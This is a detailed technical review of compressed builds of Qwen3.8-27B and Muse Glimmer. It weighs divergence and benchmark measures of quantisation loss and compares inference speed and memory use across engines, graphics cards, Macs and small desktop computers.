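Benchmarks can miss damage because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If compression makes a model fail five questions it used to get right and pass five it used to get wrong, the score stays the same even though ten answers have changed. The paper *Accuracy is Not All You Need* found that these "flips" closely track KL divergence. Unsloth cites this finding as its reason for treating KL divergence as one of the best measures.

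The opposite problem is that divergence counts harmless changes. A model that writes "begin" where the original wrote "start" has diverged without getting worse, while a single wrong character in a file path can ruin a task. An average over thousands of tokens hardly distinguishes the two. If a 4-bit build agrees with the original on 95.6% of tokens and the disagreements are independent, only 24% of its replies would still match the original word for word after 32 tokens, though nearly all the others could be just as good.

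The two measures rank some builds differently. AtomicChat's 11.1 GB file has a much lower divergence than its 9.9 GB file (0.10 compared with 0.16), but the smaller file did better in benchmarks run by another company, ByteShape, with 93.0% of the original's score compared with 90.6% for the larger file. In *Qwen3.8-27B-NVFP4*, kyaky compares two NVFP4 builds whose divergences differ by a third. Their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, are within a point of each other. Both scores are above the original's, which kyaky rightly attributes to chance.

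Even the two divergence measures can conflict. Unsloth's NVFP4 build has a higher KL divergence on code than on Chinese text, but its most likely token matches the original's more often on code. Divergence is most useful for comparing similar files on the same text, and can't be used to predict how many tasks a build will fail.

### What the benchmarks found

The most useful independent test is Migdał's *Benchmarking Qwen3.8 27B quantizations*. He spent about $3,000 on rented graphics cards. He first reproduced Alibaba's scores with the full model, which makes a faulty set-up unlikely, and then ran Unsloth's compressed versions through the same tests.

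The 17 GB Q4_K_M build was indistinguishable from the original on GPQA Diamond and IFBench. It also matched the original on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but that benchmark has only 89 agent tasks, so a score in the low seventies has a margin of error of about nine points either way. The result rules out a very large drop, but the build could still be several points worse. A 10.7 GB, 2-bit build was slightly worse on GPQA Diamond, no worse on IFBench and noticeably worse on Terminal-Bench.

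At one bit, the model scored about as well as random guessing on GPQA Diamond, and more reasoning lowered its score because it often ran out of tokens before answering. Unsloth warns against using its 1-bit builds for agents because they repeat themselves and fail to call tools properly.

Migdał found a smaller increase in output than the programmer who saw a 4-bit build reason two to three times as long as an 8-bit one. Even the 2-bit build wrote only about a quarter more tokens than the original on tasks that both solved. But runaway reasoning would show up mostly in failed tasks, so the programmer may still be right about those.

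#### ByteShape's comparison

ByteShape's *ShapeLearn-Lite Held Up. ShapeLearn Did Better*, published on 14 September 2026, compares compressed builds of Qwen3.8-27B on six Nvidia cards: the RTX 3090, 4080, 4090, 5060 Ti, 5090 and Pro 6000. The Pro 6000 has 96 GB of memory, enough to run any of the 32 builds in the comparison. ByteShape combined each build's results on several benchmarks into one score, expressed as a share of the full model's score. It also measured speed, which depends on the card.

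| Build | Bits per weight | Share of full-precision score |
|---|---|---|
| ByteShape GPU-5 | 3.84 | 99.63% |
| ISTA-DASLab GSQ-RCO-IQ3_S | 3.50 | 99.43% |
| Unsloth UD-IQ4_XS | 4.13 | 99.20% |
| Unsloth UD-Q5_K_XL | 6.10 | 99.05% |
| ByteShape GPU-4 | 3.23 | 98.72% |
| Unsloth UD-Q4_K_M | 4.79 | 97.03% |
| Unsloth UD-Q2_K_XL | 2.82 | 95.72% |

ByteShape makes two of these builds and sells model optimisation, so it is judging its own product. It also chose the tests, in which all five builds in its new release were on what it calls the frontier, meaning that no rival was both faster and more accurate. It does credit a rival build from ISTA-DASLab, a research group at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria.

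The ranking is also less precise than scores with two decimal places make it look. Unsloth's UD-Q4_K_M, the file used in the command that starts llama.cpp, scored two points below a smaller file from the same company. More bits should not make a model worse, so much of that gap is probably chance. The 0.91-point gap between ByteShape's two builds could easily be chance too.

The broader result is believable because builds from three competing groups all kept about 99% of the score at roughly four bits per weight or fewer. GPU-5 takes 13.1 GB, about 4 GB less than the usual 4-bit build. On a 24 GB card, that leaves room for about 60,000 more tokens of context.

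#### Meta's figure for Glimmer

Meta reports that Glimmer's 16.8 GB build loses 1.0% and its 19.7 GB build 0.2%, averaged over 15 benchmarks. These losses are similar to the results for Qwen, but Meta tested its own builds. The averages could also hide a large loss on a single benchmark. If 14 benchmarks didn't change and the fifteenth fell by 15%, the average loss would still be 1%. Meta says it found little or no loss on agent tasks but doesn't give separate figures for them.

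### Long agent tasks

A small loss per step can become a large one over a whole job. If compression added a one-in-a-thousand chance of a fatal mistake to each tool call, 14% of jobs with 150 calls would fail because of it. Agents notice and repair many of their mistakes, so only a test can show the real effect. The hosting company Umans argues in *GLM-5.2 NVFP4*, which is about a different model, that short, one-shot tests don't reveal the noise from quantisation. A user on Unsloth's download page reports that builds which compress every layer equally break Qwen's long reasoning but leave short tasks intact.

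Several groups have tested compressed versions of Qwen3.8-27B on long tasks, and *NariQ* (Kim, 2026) collects most of the results. The main benchmark is DeepSWE 1.1, which has 113 programming tasks. A typical task takes about 150 tool calls and 50 minutes, and the median context is 92,000 tokens. Unsloth ran the full model and many compressed builds on each task at least three times. The full model solved 45.7 tasks on average, and Unsloth's 4.16-bit build solved 41.0. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the full model scored 59.2 and the same 4.16-bit build scored 55.7.

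The contrast with ByteShape's scores is clearest for the ISTA-DASLab builds, which appear in both sets of tests. Each figure is a share of the full model's score in the same tests.

| ISTA-DASLab build | Bits per weight | ByteShape's combined score | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | DeepSWE tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSQ-RCO-IQ3_S | 3.50 | 99% | 93% | 88% |
| GSQ-RCO-IQ3_XXS | 3.00 | 94% | 87% | 63% |
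| GSQ-RCO-IQ2_S | 2.75 | 94% | 72% | 61% |
| GSQ-RCO-IQ2_XS | 2.50 | 86% | 64% | 42% |

Unsloth competes with ISTA-DASLab, but its own builds show a similar pattern. Its 2.85-bit build solves only 72% as many DeepSWE tasks as the original model. A build that keeps 99% of the original's score on a mixed set of benchmarks can evidently still solve a tenth fewer long coding tasks, so ByteShape's 99.63% doesn't establish how well GPU-5 would do as a coding agent.

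Some 4-bit builds lose less. Kim cites Nvidia's NVFP4 build, which scored within 1.6 points of the original on Terminal-Bench and, in a test by the research centre imec, solved at least as many DeepSWE tasks as the original. RadixArk's *Qwen3.8-27B-NVFP4* (2026) reports 73.8% on 84 Terminal-Bench tasks, but RadixArk didn't run the full model alongside, so the loss is hard to judge from that score.

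Losing the three or four points on Terminal-Bench that Unsloth found would still leave Qwen ahead of Glimmer, because Artificial Analysis measured a 28-point gap between the full models. Even if Glimmer lost nothing, Qwen's drop would have to be about eight times as large for the two to score the same.

#### NariQ

Kim also developed NariQ, a method for compressing the model well below four bits while preserving its ability to complete long tasks. Most builders decide what to preserve by running sample text through the model, often short passages from the web, and counting every token equally. In an agent session, most of the text can be tool output and file contents, which the model only reads. NariQ uses recordings of the full model working as an agent and measures the divergence only on tokens the model wrote. It then gives more bits to the parts of the network where compression would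 raise that divergence most. It also uses a trellis code, which encodes a run of weights together instead of rounding each one separately.

| Build | Text-only file | DeepSWE tasks solved | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | AIME (competition mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | – | 44 | 62.6 | 97.7% |
| NariQ, 3.0 bits | 10.1 GB | 47 | 63.8 | 98.3% |
| NariQ, 2.5 bits | 8.4 GB | 46 | 60.2 | 96.5% |
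| NariQ, 2.0 bits | 6.8 GB | 33 | 52.4 | 86.0% |

Kim ran each DeepSWE task only once, so the two or three extra tasks solved at 3.0 and 2.5 bits are noise, and Kim calls these builds level with the original, not better. Like ByteShape, Nari Labs is testing its own product. Its results can't be compared directly with Unsloth's either, because Kim used Claude Code as the harness and Unsloth used a simpler one.

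A build tuned on sample text from one kind of work can be noticeably worse at another. An early 2-bit version that Kim tuned only on coding sessions scored 77.3% on AIME, and adding general conversations, science and mathematics to the sample text raised the score to 86.0%. A user would see such a loss only in a benchmark that covers the weaker kind of work.

If the results hold up, they matter most for people whose graphics cards have less memory. The 2.5-bit file and the cache for a typical DeepSWE context together take up about 14.4 GB, which would just about fit on a 16 GB card. For now, the files need Nari Labs' modified version of llama.cpp, which Kim has tuned for only one generation of Nvidia cards.

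## Speed on the RTX 5090 and the limits set by inference software

The RTX 5090 has 32 GB of memory, so a 4-bit build of either model fits with memory left over. Qwen3.8-27B's speed and the space left for context depend heavily on the software. In tests on a single RTX 5090, the model has written from 42 to more than 200 tokens per second, and the space for context has ranged from 77,000 tokens to slightly more than the full window of 262,144.

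### The Tom's Hardware test

Jeffrey Kampman tested Qwen3.8-27B for *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond*, published by Tom's Hardware on 8 September 2026. He tested graphics cards in a desktop PC with a Ryzen 7 9800X3D processor, 64 GB of memory and Ubuntu 26.04. He also ran the model on three kinds of computer with unified memory: Nvidia's DGX Spark, Apple's Mac Studio and AMD's Ryzen AI Halo. Where he could, he measured speed with MTP on and off.

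Kampman thinks buyers need to check more than whether the 17 GB of weights fit in their card's memory. He asks whether enough memory remains for a useful amount of context once everything is running, how long the first token takes to arrive, and whether the model stays fast as the context fills. Someone who only chats may not notice these things, because people read slowly. An agent acts on each reply as soon as it arrives, so every delay lengthens the job.

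His main finding is that VRAM capacity alone can't overcome severe software bottlenecks. For instance, some of the programs he tried couldn't fit MTP into the memory of some machines. The article is for the site's paying members, and its speed figures don't seem to have appeared anywhere else. But other testers have published their full results, and they ran into the same kinds of bottleneck.

### Two builds on the same card

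gittensor-model-hub's *Qwen3.8-27B-NVFP4-RTX5090* compares two NVFP4 builds on one RTX 5090. One is the publisher's own and the other is Unsloth's.

| | gittensor-model-hub's build, in vLLM | Unsloth's build, in SGLang |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in memory | 18.8 GB | 22.7 GB |
| Room for an 8-bit KV cache | 275,941 tokens | 77,184 tokens |
| Decode speed, short prompt | 80.6 tokens/s | 42.4 tokens/s |
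| Decode speed, about 61,000 tokens in context | 74.3 tokens/s | 40.0 tokens/s |
| Wait for the first token, prompt of about 62,000 tokens | 8.5 s | 11.1 s |

Both builds fit on the card, but only the first leaves room for the whole context window. An 8-bit cache takes 32 KiB per token, so the extra 3.9 GB of weights in Unsloth's build takes the space of about 120,000 tokens of context. The actual difference in context between the builds is 199,000 tokens, so roughly another 2.5 GB must have gone to something else, probably memory that SGLang reserved for its own use.

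The speeds don't follow from file size either. If size were the only difference, Unsloth's build would write about 67 tokens per second instead of 42.4. The publisher timed its own build in vLLM and Unsloth's in SGLang, so part of the gap may come from the engine, or from how well SGLang handles Unsloth's build. *Qwen3.8-27B on DGX Spark using vllm* supports this explanation. In its test, Unsloth's build ran 30–34% faster than Alibaba's official 8-bit build, about as much as its smaller size would suggest.

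The smaller and larger builds each answered 45 of 60 test questions correctly, but 60 questions are too few to reveal a small loss of accuracy.

### How close the measured speed comes to the limit

The first build nearly reaches the limit set by memory bandwidth. FriendliAI's *Why this is free speed* gives the size of its weights as 18.80 GiB, or 20.2 GB, and its speed as 81.6 tokens per second in another run. If the chip reads all the weights once per token:

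```
20.2 GB × 81.6 tokens per second ≈ 1,650 GB/s
1,650 ÷ 1,792 = 92% of the card's bandwidth
```

That estimate is somewhat too high because it includes the whole 2.54 GB table that converts tokens into numbers, and the model looks up only one row at a time. Leaving the table out gives about 1,440 GB/s, or 80%.

FriendliAI's page also describes a better test of the theory, because it compares the predicted effect of a change with the measured effect. The table that converts the model's results back into tokens is the same size, but the chip reads all of it for every token. According to the theory, compressing this table from 2.54 GB to 0.72 GB should raise the speed to 89.7 tokens per second, and the measured speed was 88.45.

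By the same calculation, Unsloth's build in SGLang used only about 58% of the bandwidth. *Your GPU Is Mostly Waiting* (Bartlett, 2026) reports 42.1 tokens per second for a 16.7 GiB build of Qwen3.8-27B on an older card, the RTX 3090, which is 81% of the speed that the card's 936 GB/s bandwidth allows. Software that uses 80% or more of the bandwidth has little speed left to gain in plain decoding. A figure below 60% suggests that something in the set-up is wasting time.

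### Missing support for a number format

A chip does its arithmetic by running kernels, small programs that engineers write and tune for a particular chip and number format. If an engine has no suitable kernel, it may fail to load the model or convert the weights to a supported format before each calculation. Conversion slows decode less than prefill, because the chip has spare computing power only during decode.

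The chips that can run NVFP4, Nvidia's Blackwell generation, don't all use the same kernels. The RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card, belong to a variant called SM120. *SM120 (RTX PRO 6000) NVFP4 MoE Performance Report* describes an attempt in the first half of 2026 to run Qwen3.5-397B on four of the workstation cards. The engine's check for NVFP4 support wrongly excluded SM120. The author corrected the check in five files, but the kernels that handle the experts in mixture-of-experts models still failed when they ran. Qwen3.8-27B is a dense model, so it doesn't need those kernels.

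An engine can also run without errors and still be much slower than it should be. A DGX Spark owner describes one case in *From 20 to 35 TPS on Qwen3-Next-NVFP4 w/ FlashInfer 12.1f*. Compiling FlashInfer, a library of kernels, for version 12.1 of Nvidia's chip design instead of 12.0 raised the same model's speed on the same machine from 20 to 35 tokens per second.

AMD owners have a similar problem, because the big engines have to support many kinds of hardware and can't tune for each one. devnull.land's *AMD-specific fork of llama.cpp* (2026) reports that a few patches raised decode speed on one AMD card from 35 to 55 tokens per second and prefill from 700 to 1,300. The same post warns that some of the new specialised engines gain speed by changing what the model computes, so their answers can differ. Strata, for example, favours experts that are already in VRAM over the ones the model would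 normally use. That shortcut can't affect a dense model.

### Missing support for MTP, and what it costs in memory

An engine without MTP support doesn't use Qwen's built-in drafter and generates one token at a time. llama.cpp gained MTP support on 16 May 2026, three months before Qwen3.8-27B came out. Coffie, in *Benchmarking llama.cpp's new MTP support on Strix Halo*, tested it within hours and expected LM Studio and Ollama, a similar application, to take a while to offer it. Users of such applications may therefore lack a feature that the engine already has.

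Where MTP works, it can use a surprising amount of memory. gittensor-model-hub measured three ways of running its build on the RTX 5090, using the same 240 prompts.

| Drafter | Decode speed | Tokens per check | Memory for the drafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 tokens/s | 1 | – |
| Built-in MTP head | 136.9 tokens/s | 2.76 | 5.53 GB |
| Separate DSpark drafter, 4-bit | 155.8 tokens/s | 2.89 | 1.41 GB |

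The MTP head is only 0.85 GB. Adding a second copy of each of the two 2.54 GB vocabulary tables would bring the total to 5.93 GB, or 5.53 GiB. The match is so close that the engine had probably loaded both tables twice. Sharing the main model's tables would free about 5 GB, enough for more than 150,000 tokens of 8-bit cache.

DSpark is another design for a separate drafter, and gittensor-model-hub trained one to imitate its own compressed build. This drafter takes up much less memory than the MTP head, but it cuts the longest possible context from 262,000 tokens to about 116,000 because it needs its own cache, which the engine makes large enough for the whole window. On a 32 GB card, the user has to choose between the full context and nearly double the speed.

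The gain also depends on the task. The DSpark drafter averages 4.4 tokens per check on mathematics, 3.8 on code and 2.5 in chat. The average drops to 2.3 on long documents, probably because the drafter's training texts were at most 2,048 tokens long. In vLLM's tests on AMD's server cards, the effect on speed also varied with the drafting method, the number of guesses and the workload.

The highest speeds for Qwen3.8-27B on the RTX 5090 come from SGLang with a block drafter called DFlash2. *Still 141 tok/s Per Stream at 8-Way Concurrency* (2026) quotes SGLang's own result of 206.1 tokens per second on one card, with an 8,192-token prompt and a 1,024-token answer. Meta reports 233.4 tokens per second for Glimmer with its DFlash drafter on the same card. The prompts and drafters differ, so these figures don't show which model is faster.

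The same article, which warrants some caution because its closing note says two AI models researched and wrote it, describes a home server with two RTX 5090s. Splitting the model across both cards halves the data each card reads per token, which could in theory almost double the speed. The article reports 256 tokens per second for one card and 282 for two, a gain of only 10%. It concludes that the connection between the cards isn't slowing them down, but the small gain suggests that the connection, the drafter or some other overhead is limiting the speed.

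### Memory reserved in advance

When vLLM starts, it reserves a share of the graphics memory, set by the user, for the weights, the cache and its working space. gittensor-model-hub's build has room for about 276,000 tokens of cache when the share is 97%, but only about 205,000 at 90%, which is too few for the full window. The difference is 2.2 GB of memory, which holds about 70,000 tokens with an 8-bit cache.

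On a computer with unified memory, a large share takes memory away from every other program. PassingByPixels's *Qwen3.8-27B-NVFP4* explains that on a DGX Spark the share applies to the whole pool of 121.7 GiB, so a setting of 0.7 reserves 85 GiB, several times what the weights need. The page recommends 0.35.

With careful settings, MTP and a long context can both fit in memory. bernhardbrieger's *Qwen3.8-27B-NVFP4* is 20.6 GB including the MTP head, and its maker checked that it can serve a 160,000-token context in vLLM with an 8-bit cache.

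Storing the cache in fewer bits would help further. *NVFP4 vs FP8 KV Cache on RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell* shows that SGLang can store the cache in NVFP4 on Blackwell chips, which fits considerably more tokens than an eight-bit cache. The test used a four-billion-parameter model, so it doesn't show how the lower precision would affect Qwen3.8-27B on long tasks.

### Slow prefill at long context

A long prompt can make the user wait more than a minute, even on the RTX 5090. gittensor-model-hub timed its build on prompts of increasing length.

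| Prompt length | Wait for the first token | Average reading speed |
|---|---|---|
| 61,775 tokens | 8.5 s | 7,300 tokens/s |
| 121,625 tokens | 26.3 s | 4,600 tokens/s |
| 182,425 tokens | 53.8 s | 3,400 tokens/s |
| 242,686 tokens | 90.3 s | 2,700 tokens/s |

Doubling the prompt roughly triples the wait. A simple formula, with n for the prompt length in thousands of tokens, fits all four measurements to within 1%:

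```
seconds ≈ 0.058·n + 0.0013·n²
```

The first term covers work that is the same for every token, such as the feed-forward networks and the Gated DeltaNet layers. The second covers full attention, where doubling the text quadruples the comparisons. For the longest prompt, the first term comes to about 14 seconds and the second to about 76. The 16 of Qwen's 64 layers that use full attention therefore probably account for more than 80% of the wait.

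Better software can't reduce this time much. Based on the number and size of its attention heads, Qwen3.8-27B needs about 12 quadrillion operations to compute attention over 242,686 tokens. Finishing in 76 seconds requires about 150 trillion operations per second, which is already a high rate for a consumer card. Speculative decoding doesn't help because it speeds up only the writing of the output.

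Slower hardware has the problem at much shorter lengths. Bartlett's RTX 3090 reads a prompt of 4,100 tokens at 1,540 tokens per second, using the earlier Qwen3.5-27B. Even if it kept up that speed, a prompt of 62,000 tokens would take 40 seconds, compared with 8.5 on the RTX 5090. Four small workstation cards working together also slow down as prompts get longer. In *Qwen3.8-27B-MTP-NVFP4*, sakamakismile measured 3,820 tokens per second for a prompt of 8,000 tokens and 2,363 for one of 100,000.

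Prefix caching lets the inference engine avoid processing the same text twice. Most of what an agent sends at each step, such as its instructions and list of tools, is identical to the step before, so the engine reuses its earlier work on that part and processes only what is new. The owner of the two-card server counted 224 million prompt tokens in a day, of which 182 million (81%) came from the cache. For an agent, losing the prefix cache can matter more than any difference in raw speed.

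### Poor handling of parallel requests

Many agents start helpers that search or read files while the main agent continues, so the engine receives several requests at once. This needn't slow each request much, because the engine can read the weights once for all of them. In vLLM on the RTX 5090, without a drafter, gittensor-model-hub's build generates 80.6 tokens per second for a single request. With 16 requests at once, it generates 68.2 tokens per second for each, or more than 1,000 in total.

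Other engines don't always do this as well. *推論エンジンはどれを選ぶ？* (moguca, 2026) compared llama.cpp with EXL3 on an RTX 3090 with 24 GB of memory, running Qwen3.8-27B at the same number of bits per weight on both engines. One developer maintains EXL3, also known as ExLlamaV3, which is designed for consumer graphics cards.

| Test | llama.cpp | EXL3 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 1,160 tokens/s | 995 tokens/s |
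| Decode, one request | 59.3 tokens/s | 63.1 tokens/s |
| Decode, four requests in total | 142.2 tokens/s | 121.8 tokens/s |
| Longest context for one request | 131,072 tokens | 190,000 tokens |
| Main task and side task together | 5.2 s | 2.4 s |
| Questions about images, four at a time | 32.7 per minute | 42.6 per minute |

llama.cpp reads prompts 17% faster and writes four answers at once 17% faster. The article's summary also calls it 17% faster at writing a single answer, but its table has EXL3 ahead there by 6%. Despite losing on prefill, EXL3 finished a main task and a side task together in less than half the time, and moguca switched to it.

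The reason is how each engine divides the cache. When set up for two requests and 262,144 tokens, llama.cpp gives each request a fixed half, so half the cache sits empty when only one is running. This suits agents badly, because the main agent usually has a long history and the helpers have short ones. EXL3 keeps one shared pool and allocates each request the space it needs. If the pool runs out, new requests wait.

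llama.cpp has an option for a common pool too, called `--kv-unified`, but it made matters worse in this test. Requests pushed each other's saved prefixes out of the cache, so the engine had to read the same instructions and tool list again each time. The wait for the first token rose from 0.25 seconds to about five, and the number of short replies fell from 146 to 40 per minute.

moguca measured everything once, on one card, so the differences of 6% and 17% are less certain than the large ones. EXL3's developer also says that the engine still needs work on the RTX 3090's generation of chips, and it may do better on newer cards.

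Running requests in parallel doesn't help when the prompts are long. When moguca ran four long prompts at once, the speed was 0.66 times that of running them one by one. Prefill already keeps the chip busy, so the requests compete for the same computing power, and changing the engine wouldn't fix that.

Parallel requests also use up the idle computing power that speculative decoding depends on. On its four workstation cards, sakamakismile found that MTP raised total speed by 48% for one request but by only 22% for eight at once. moguca still found it better to leave MTP on.

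### What newer releases have fixed

llama.cpp reached version 1.0.0 on 13 November 2026, according to ggml-org's *llama.cpp v1.0.0* (2026), the developers' announcement. The site homebrewserver.club soon reported that, with MTP on, Qwen3.5-27B wrote 52–55% faster on an RTX 3090 than with a build from five days earlier. Speed without MTP hadn't changed. Bartlett published his predictions before repeating the test. He confirmed the higher speed but found that the new version wasn't the cause. Comparisons between releases are easy to get wrong in this way, because a different setting can have a larger effect than months of development.

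The Stack Sentinel's *llama.cpp performance by build* (2026) avoids some of these problems by running three builds on the same card, with the same model, in one session. The newest build read a 512-token prompt twice as fast as the oldest, at 1,751 tokens per second compared with 872. Speed on the other five workloads showed no clear change. Running the same build twice gave results within 0.5% of each other, so the doubling is real, but the prompt was very short, so the result is weak evidence of how quickly a newer build would read a long contract.

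Support for number formats has improved the most. llama.cpp relies on the ggml library, and ggml-org's *Release v1.0.0* lists support for FP8 and faster kernels. Version 1.1.0 extended support for NVFP4 on 25 November, according to Local Model Watch's *ggml v1.1.0リリース* (2026). Version 1.2.0, released on 4 December, added support for the scaling factors that FP8 and NVFP4 files use and a new interface for FlashAttention, a fast way of computing attention, according to Local Model Watch's *ggml v1.2.0リリース* (2026). An engine can have these features before the applications built on it do, as happened with MTP.

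vLLM could already run NVFP4 builds of Qwen3.8-27B by August. PassingByPixels names version 0.25.1 as the minimum for its build, while sakamakismile's runs on 0.22.0, so the requirement seems to depend on how the builder made the file. With version 0.27.1, the RTX 5090 can hold the model's entire context window.

It is less clear whether llama.cpp now handles parallel requests better. Local Model Watch's *llama.cpp v1.1.0リリース* (2026) describes how version 1.1.0, released on 26 November, replaced the interface through which programs submit batches of tokens and moved speculative decoding into a separate part of the code. Both changes could make it easier to handle several requests at once, but neither is a fix for the lost prefixes that moguca found in August, and nobody seems to have repeated that test on the new version.

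## Speed on laptops and small desktop computers

A 4-bit build of Muse Glimmer or Qwen3.8-27B needs a graphics card with 24 GB of memory or roughly 32 GB of unified memory, which only high-end laptops have. On laptops and small desktops with enough memory, the models mostly generate between 11 and 28 tokens per second without speculative decoding. That is faster than most people read, but the wait for an answer is long when the model first generates thousands of tokens of reasoning.

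### Which laptops can hold a 4-bit build

Virtualization Review (2026) tested a Lenovo ThinkPad whose RTX 5060 graphics card has 8 GB of VRAM, the most common configuration, and recommends models of 7 to 14 billion parameters for it. A 17 GB build would leave more than half of its weights in the laptop's ordinary memory. If 10 GB ends up there and this memory delivers 100 GB/s, reading those weights takes a tenth of a second per token, so the laptop can't generate more than ten tokens per second, however fast its graphics card is.

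A few large laptops have graphics cards with 24 GB of memory. They include the ASUS ROG Strix Scar 18 with an RTX 5090, which TechTactician's *Best Laptops For AI and LLMs in 2026* ranks first, and the Dell Pro Max 18 Plus, the fastest laptop that the hardware testing site StorageReview has tested. The laptop RTX 5090 is much weaker than the desktop card of the same name, which has 32 GB. Hardware Corner's *Best Laptop for LLMs like Llama and DeepSeek (2025 Update)* gives the laptop card's bandwidth as 896 GB/s, half the desktop figure. That bandwidth limits a 17 GB model to 53 tokens per second, still about twice what a MacBook with an M4 Max chip achieves.

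A Mac with 24 GB of unified memory is borderline for running these models. Such a Mac can give a model 18.0 GB, and apxml's *Muse Glimmer 30B* estimates that 4-bit Glimmer needs 16.9 GB with a short context. But that estimate assumes 14 GB of weights, and Meta's smaller file is 16.8 GB. This raises the total to 19.7 GB, which won't fit unless the engine needs less working space than apxml assumes. TerminalBytes' *Run Qwen3.8 27B locally* (2026) recommends 32 GB for the 4-bit build of Qwen. AMD (2026) advises giving the model about 24 GB of graphics memory, which would leave about 8 GB for everything else on a 32 GB machine.

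A computer can have enough memory for a model and still run it too slowly to be useful. An HP EliteBook with 32 GB of memory, StorageReview's pick among thin laptops, generated 37 tokens per second with Llama 3.2 3B, which has three billion parameters. A dense model with 27 billion parameters, nine times as many, would generate about four tokens per second if compressed equally.

### Meta's test of Glimmer

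Meta timed its 17 GB build of Glimmer, one request at a time, on two MacBooks and a desktop RTX 5090.

| Machine | Without a drafter | With the DFlash drafter | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacBook, M4 Max | 23.7 tokens/s | 37.8 tokens/s | 1.5× |
| MacBook, M5 Max | 26.6 tokens/s | 50.2 tokens/s | 1.8× |
| RTX 5090 | 74.9 tokens/s | 233.4 tokens/s | 3.1× |

The M4 Max runs at about a third of the RTX 5090's speed without the drafter and a sixth with it. Meta used ExecuTorch on the MacBooks and llama.cpp on the RTX 5090, so the difference in software may account for part of the gap.

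ExecuTorch doesn't seem to have slowed the M4 Max much, though. *Muse-Glimmer-30B (text decoder)* reports 26.7 tokens per second on a desktop Mac with an M4 Max, using Apple's Core AI software, and describes this as 12.6% faster than Meta's figure. The Core AI file is 16.35 GB and Meta's ExecuTorch file is 17.9 GB. The smaller file alone should make the model 9.5% faster, which leaves a gain of only about 3% from the engine.

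Meta describes its prompts only as "a diverse prompt set", but speeds with DFlash depend heavily on the prompt. OpensourceWTF's *Muse Glimmer 30B MLX q4* gives separate results for three coding prompts on an M5 Max. DFlash made Glimmer 2.18 times as fast on repetitive code, 1.54 times on a short prompt and only 1.04 times on varied code. The best block length was 16 positions for the repetitive code and four for the varied code. A programmer could therefore get more than Meta's average speed-up or almost none.

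PyTorch reports 21.6 tokens per second on a MacBook with an M5 Pro and 64 GB of memory, and 33.0 with DFlash. These speeds are surprisingly high for a chip with about half the M5 Max's memory bandwidth. Both figures come from a single demonstration with one picture.

### Qwen3.8-27B on Macs

TerminalBytes ran Qwen3.8-27B on a Mac Studio desktop with an M3 Ultra chip and 256 GB of memory. The 4-bit results are averages of five runs in Ollama.

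| | Qwen3.6-27B, 4-bit | Qwen3.8-27B, 4-bit | Qwen3.8-27B, 1-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine or application | Ollama | Ollama | llama.cpp |
| File size | 17 GB | 17 GB | 6.7 GB |
| Decode speed | 28.6 tokens/s | 14.0 tokens/s | 27.2 tokens/s |
| Prompt reading speed | 95 tokens/s | 93 tokens/s | 309 tokens/s |
| Tokens per answer | 1,950–3,340 | 890–1,090 | – |

Qwen3.8-27B generated text half as fast as Qwen3.6-27B. Memory bandwidth can't explain the difference, because the two models' files are the same size. Immature support for hybrid attention, which TerminalBytes blames, is an unlikely cause because Qwen3.6-27B uses the same kind of attention and the two models processed prompts equally fast.

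MTP is a more likely cause. *MTP speculation is net-negative under Ollama's GGUF path, strongly positive under MLX*, a post on Qwen's Hugging Face page, reports that MTP slowed the model down in Ollama on an M4 Pro but made it much faster in MLX, Apple's machine-learning framework. The post also explains that speculative decoding can be detected from the output speed, because it produces predictable text faster than unpredictable text. Without it, speed hardly depends on the content. In TerminalBytes' runs, Qwen3.6-27B stayed between 28.5 and 28.8 tokens per second, while Qwen3.8-27B varied from 13.2 to 15.4. So Ollama was probably using MTP for the newer model, and turning it off might have recovered much of the lost speed.

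Qwen3.8-27B still finished slightly sooner in one comparison, in 67 seconds against 72, because it wrote fewer than half as many tokens. Artificial Analysis, however, found that it wrote far more than most models. The TerminalBytes runs don't show what happens when the model reasons at length, because they asked for answers of 200 to 500 words, and a total of about 1,000 tokens leaves little room for reasoning.

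The 1-bit build would fit on many ordinary laptops, but it isn't a good substitute. It correctly explained why Canberra is Australia's capital, but when asked for a one-line shell command, it gave one that worked and then wrote 400 tokens of alternatives without settling on an answer. TerminalBytes suggests a 2-bit build for computers with 16 GB. The smallest version Unsloth recommends for tool calls is its 9.8 GB one.

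The Mac's graphics unit drew 64 watts while the 4-bit build was writing, and another monitoring program showed the whole system reaching 291 watts.

Software written around MTP runs Qwen3.8-27B much faster on a Mac. *Qwen3.8 27B MTPLX Bare Speed* reports 65.2 tokens per second on a coding task at medium effort with the MTPLX engine. The main model accepted 95% of the drafter's first predictions, 86% of its second and 78% of its third. On long reasoning at extra high effort, the speed fell to 32–36 tokens per second. One answer of 52,740 tokens took 27 minutes. It would have taken about 50 minutes at the speed the page gives for LM Studio on the same task.

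### Small desktop computers

Small desktops with a lot of unified memory are the main alternative to a large graphics card. Voltgrid News' *A 128 GB AI Box Costs $3,499.99 on Strix Halo* (2026) compares prices for 128 GB machines on 28 November. The cheapest with Strix Halo, AMD's Ryzen AI Max series, cost $3,499.99, and the cheapest with Nvidia's RTX Spark cost $5,999.99. The cheapest in stock with Nvidia's GB10, the chip in the DGX Spark, cost $7,901. A 64 GB DGX Spark starts at $4,999, according to Kampman's *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline* (2026).

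StorageReview tested Qwen3.8-27B on four small computers, all using the usual Q4_K_M format in llama.cpp. Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026) collects the results.

| Computer | Chip or card | One request | Eight requests in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corsair FlexPrime V20C | Intel Arc Pro B70 | 19.8 tokens/s | 35.4 tokens/s |
| ASUS ProArt GR1X | Nvidia RTX Spark | 13.1 tokens/s | 40.0 tokens/s |
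| MSI EdgeMesa N | Nvidia RTX Spark | 13.0 tokens/s | 39.8 tokens/s |
| Dell Pro Precision, 64 GB | Nvidia GB10 | 11.0 tokens/s | 35.3 tokens/s |

The Corsair, at $3,999.99, is the fastest for one user because its graphics card has its own memory. That memory delivers 608 GB/s, compared with 273 GB/s for the GB10, so a 17 GB model can generate at most 36 tokens per second on the Corsair and 16 on the GB10. Extra unified memory doesn't increase speed once the model fits, and a 128 GB Dell with the same GB10 chip generated 11.2 tokens per second.

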